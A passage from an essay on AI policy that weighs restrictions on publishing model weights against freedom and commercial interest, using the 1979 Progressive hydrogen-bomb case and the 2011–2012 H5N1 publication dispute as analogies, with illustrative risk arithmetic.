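A US federal court considered a similar conflict in 1979, when the government asked it to stop *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, from publishing an article by Howard Morland on how hydrogen bombs work. The magazine argued that Morland had used publicly available information and that secrecy prevented citizens from making informed decisions about nuclear weapons. In a talk recorded by MPR (1979), a public radio network, the magazine's editor recalled that it had been making this complaint about secrecy since 1953.

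In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Warren (1979) ordered *The Progressive* not to publish the technical parts of an article about the hydrogen bomb. Warren admitted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, because it takes a large industry and many skilled scientists, but he thought the article might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He also found no plausible reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

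In the opinion, Warren reasoned that people have to be alive to enjoy freedom of speech, and that after a nuclear war "the right to publish becomes moot". Warren also described a "disparity of risk". Deaths are permanent, whereas people can repeal a bad law or overthrow a dictator.

Warren acknowledged the opposing view of Patrick Henry, the American revolutionary who preferred death to life without liberty. But Henry was speaking about his own life, while a publisher who helps someone start a nuclear war makes that choice for everyone, including people who would rather live without liberty than die.

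Only living people can be free, so extinction would destroy freedom as well as life. Even someone who cares only about freedom therefore has a reason to prevent it. But it doesn't follow that every slight threat to survival matters more than freedom. People have to be alive to enjoy travelling, yet they reasonably accept a small risk of death in order to travel.

Such a person could compare the two losses directly. Suppose a restriction reduces the value of everyone's freedom by a thousandth for five years, and humanity can otherwise expect to last 500 years. The restriction then removes 1 part in 100,000 of all the freedom people can expect to have, so measured in freedom alone, it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 100,000. These figures are invented, but the same comparison could lead a supporter of freedom to accept some restrictions and reject others.

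### How two attempts at secrecy ended

The order against *The Progressive* lasted only months. First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* explains that other newspapers published the secret information, the government dropped its case, and the magazine printed the article in November 1979. No country is publicly known to have built a hydrogen bomb with the article's help, though this doesn't prove that Warren misjudged the risk, because a small chance of disaster usually doesn't lead to one.

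The government had an unusually strong legal basis. The Atomic Energy Act forbids people from communicating "Restricted Data" if they have reason to believe that doing so will harm the United States or help another country. An article in the New York Law Journal discusses the theory that such information is "born classified", or secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out. The United States has no comparable law for model weights.

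Safety concerns also delayed the publication of research on bird flu. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in the United States created versions of the H5N1 virus that could spread between ferrets. That December a US government advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out important details. Supporters of full publication argued that the details would help scientists monitor wild viruses and prepare for a pandemic. In January 2012 the researchers agreed to a pause in their work, which lasted about a year.

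Officials had hoped to send the missing details only to scientists who needed them, but they found no workable way to do so. In March, after the researchers had revised the papers and supplied more information, the board voted to support publishing both, unanimously for Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers came out by the end of June.

In both cases the authorities wanted to remove a dangerous part and publish the rest. This would be harder with a model than it was with text, because nobody can reliably remove a single skill from finished weights. Suppressing a whole model also takes more away from legitimate users. Readers of *The Progressive* could debate nuclear policy without the technical passages, but a description of a model is of little use to a hospital that needs its own copy.

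On the other hand, a model can help an attacker more than an article can. Morland's readers had to understand the physics and solve the remaining problems themselves, while a model can answer follow-up questions and correct mistakes. Few organisations can train a leading model, whereas other writers could piece together the hydrogen bomb secret from public sources. Withholding weights is therefore more likely to work than the order against *The Progressive* was, and the public would lose more.

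### Restrictions that outlast the emergency

Governments often keep powers they took during a crisis. President Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and his successors were still renewing it more than 45 years later. A government that could ban dangerous models might gradually extend the ban to models that embarrass it or compete with companies it favours.

The longer a restriction lasts, the more it must reduce the risk of extinction to be worth having. In the earlier example, a five-year restriction had to lower the chance of extinction by one in 100,000 to justify the loss of freedom. A restriction lasting all 500 years would have to lower it by one in 1,000, or 100 times as much.

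Legislators can reduce this danger by writing an expiry date into the law, limiting it to specific abilities such as designing pathogens, and letting courts review each decision. Expiry dates help less if legislators renew the law out of habit. A requirement to show each time that a particular model is dangerous would be harder to meet without evidence. The order against *The Progressive* also shows that a government sometimes has to abandon a restriction that has stopped working.

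Warren's disparity of risk is somewhat reassuring, because people can usually undo a bad law. But a government with AI systems that monitored everyone and commanded its weapons might not need the cooperation of soldiers and officials, whose refusal to obey has brought down dictators. If such a regime could last indefinitely, losing freedom could be as irreversible as extinction. That possibility should be included in *b*, and it gives even someone concerned mainly with survival a reason to prefer narrow restrictions with independent oversight.

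### Where commercial interest ranks

The fourth premise groups freedom with revenue, but the two matter for different reasons. Many people think freedom of expression matters even when it has no further benefits. A company's revenue matters mainly because it benefits people, for example by paying wages and funding research, and because it reflects the value customers get from a product. If one company's gain is a competitor's loss, it adds little to *B*.

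Those real benefits can still be large enough to matter. Greenblatt's estimates implied that a life was worth between $1 million and $10 million. At those values, 8,200 expected deaths equal a loss of $8.2 billion to $82 billion. Someone who counts only living people could therefore accept a one-in-a-million risk of extinction for a release that brought the world more than $82 billion in benefits. That threshold would be far higher for someone who also gives weight to a long future. People who find any such price offensive may be drawn to absolute priority, but that principle would also require them to ground planes.

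A developer's shareholders receive the profit from a risk that everyone shares, and no company could compensate the victims of an existential catastrophe. The developer's willingness to take that risk for money is therefore poor evidence that it is worthwhile for the public.

Some people regard the freedom to trade as a right in itself, which would give commercial interests more protection than their benefits alone would justify. But a right to sell something doesn't ordinarily include a right to endanger people who never agreed to the sale. The freedom to trade would therefore give much stronger protection to a company that sold a harmless model than to one that published a model capable of helping to start a pandemic.

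Ranking profit below freedom doesn't favour either side of the dispute over open weights. Under that ranking, Nvidia's chip sales are a weak reason to publish a dangerous model, and Anthropic's subscription income is an equally weak reason to restrict a safe one.
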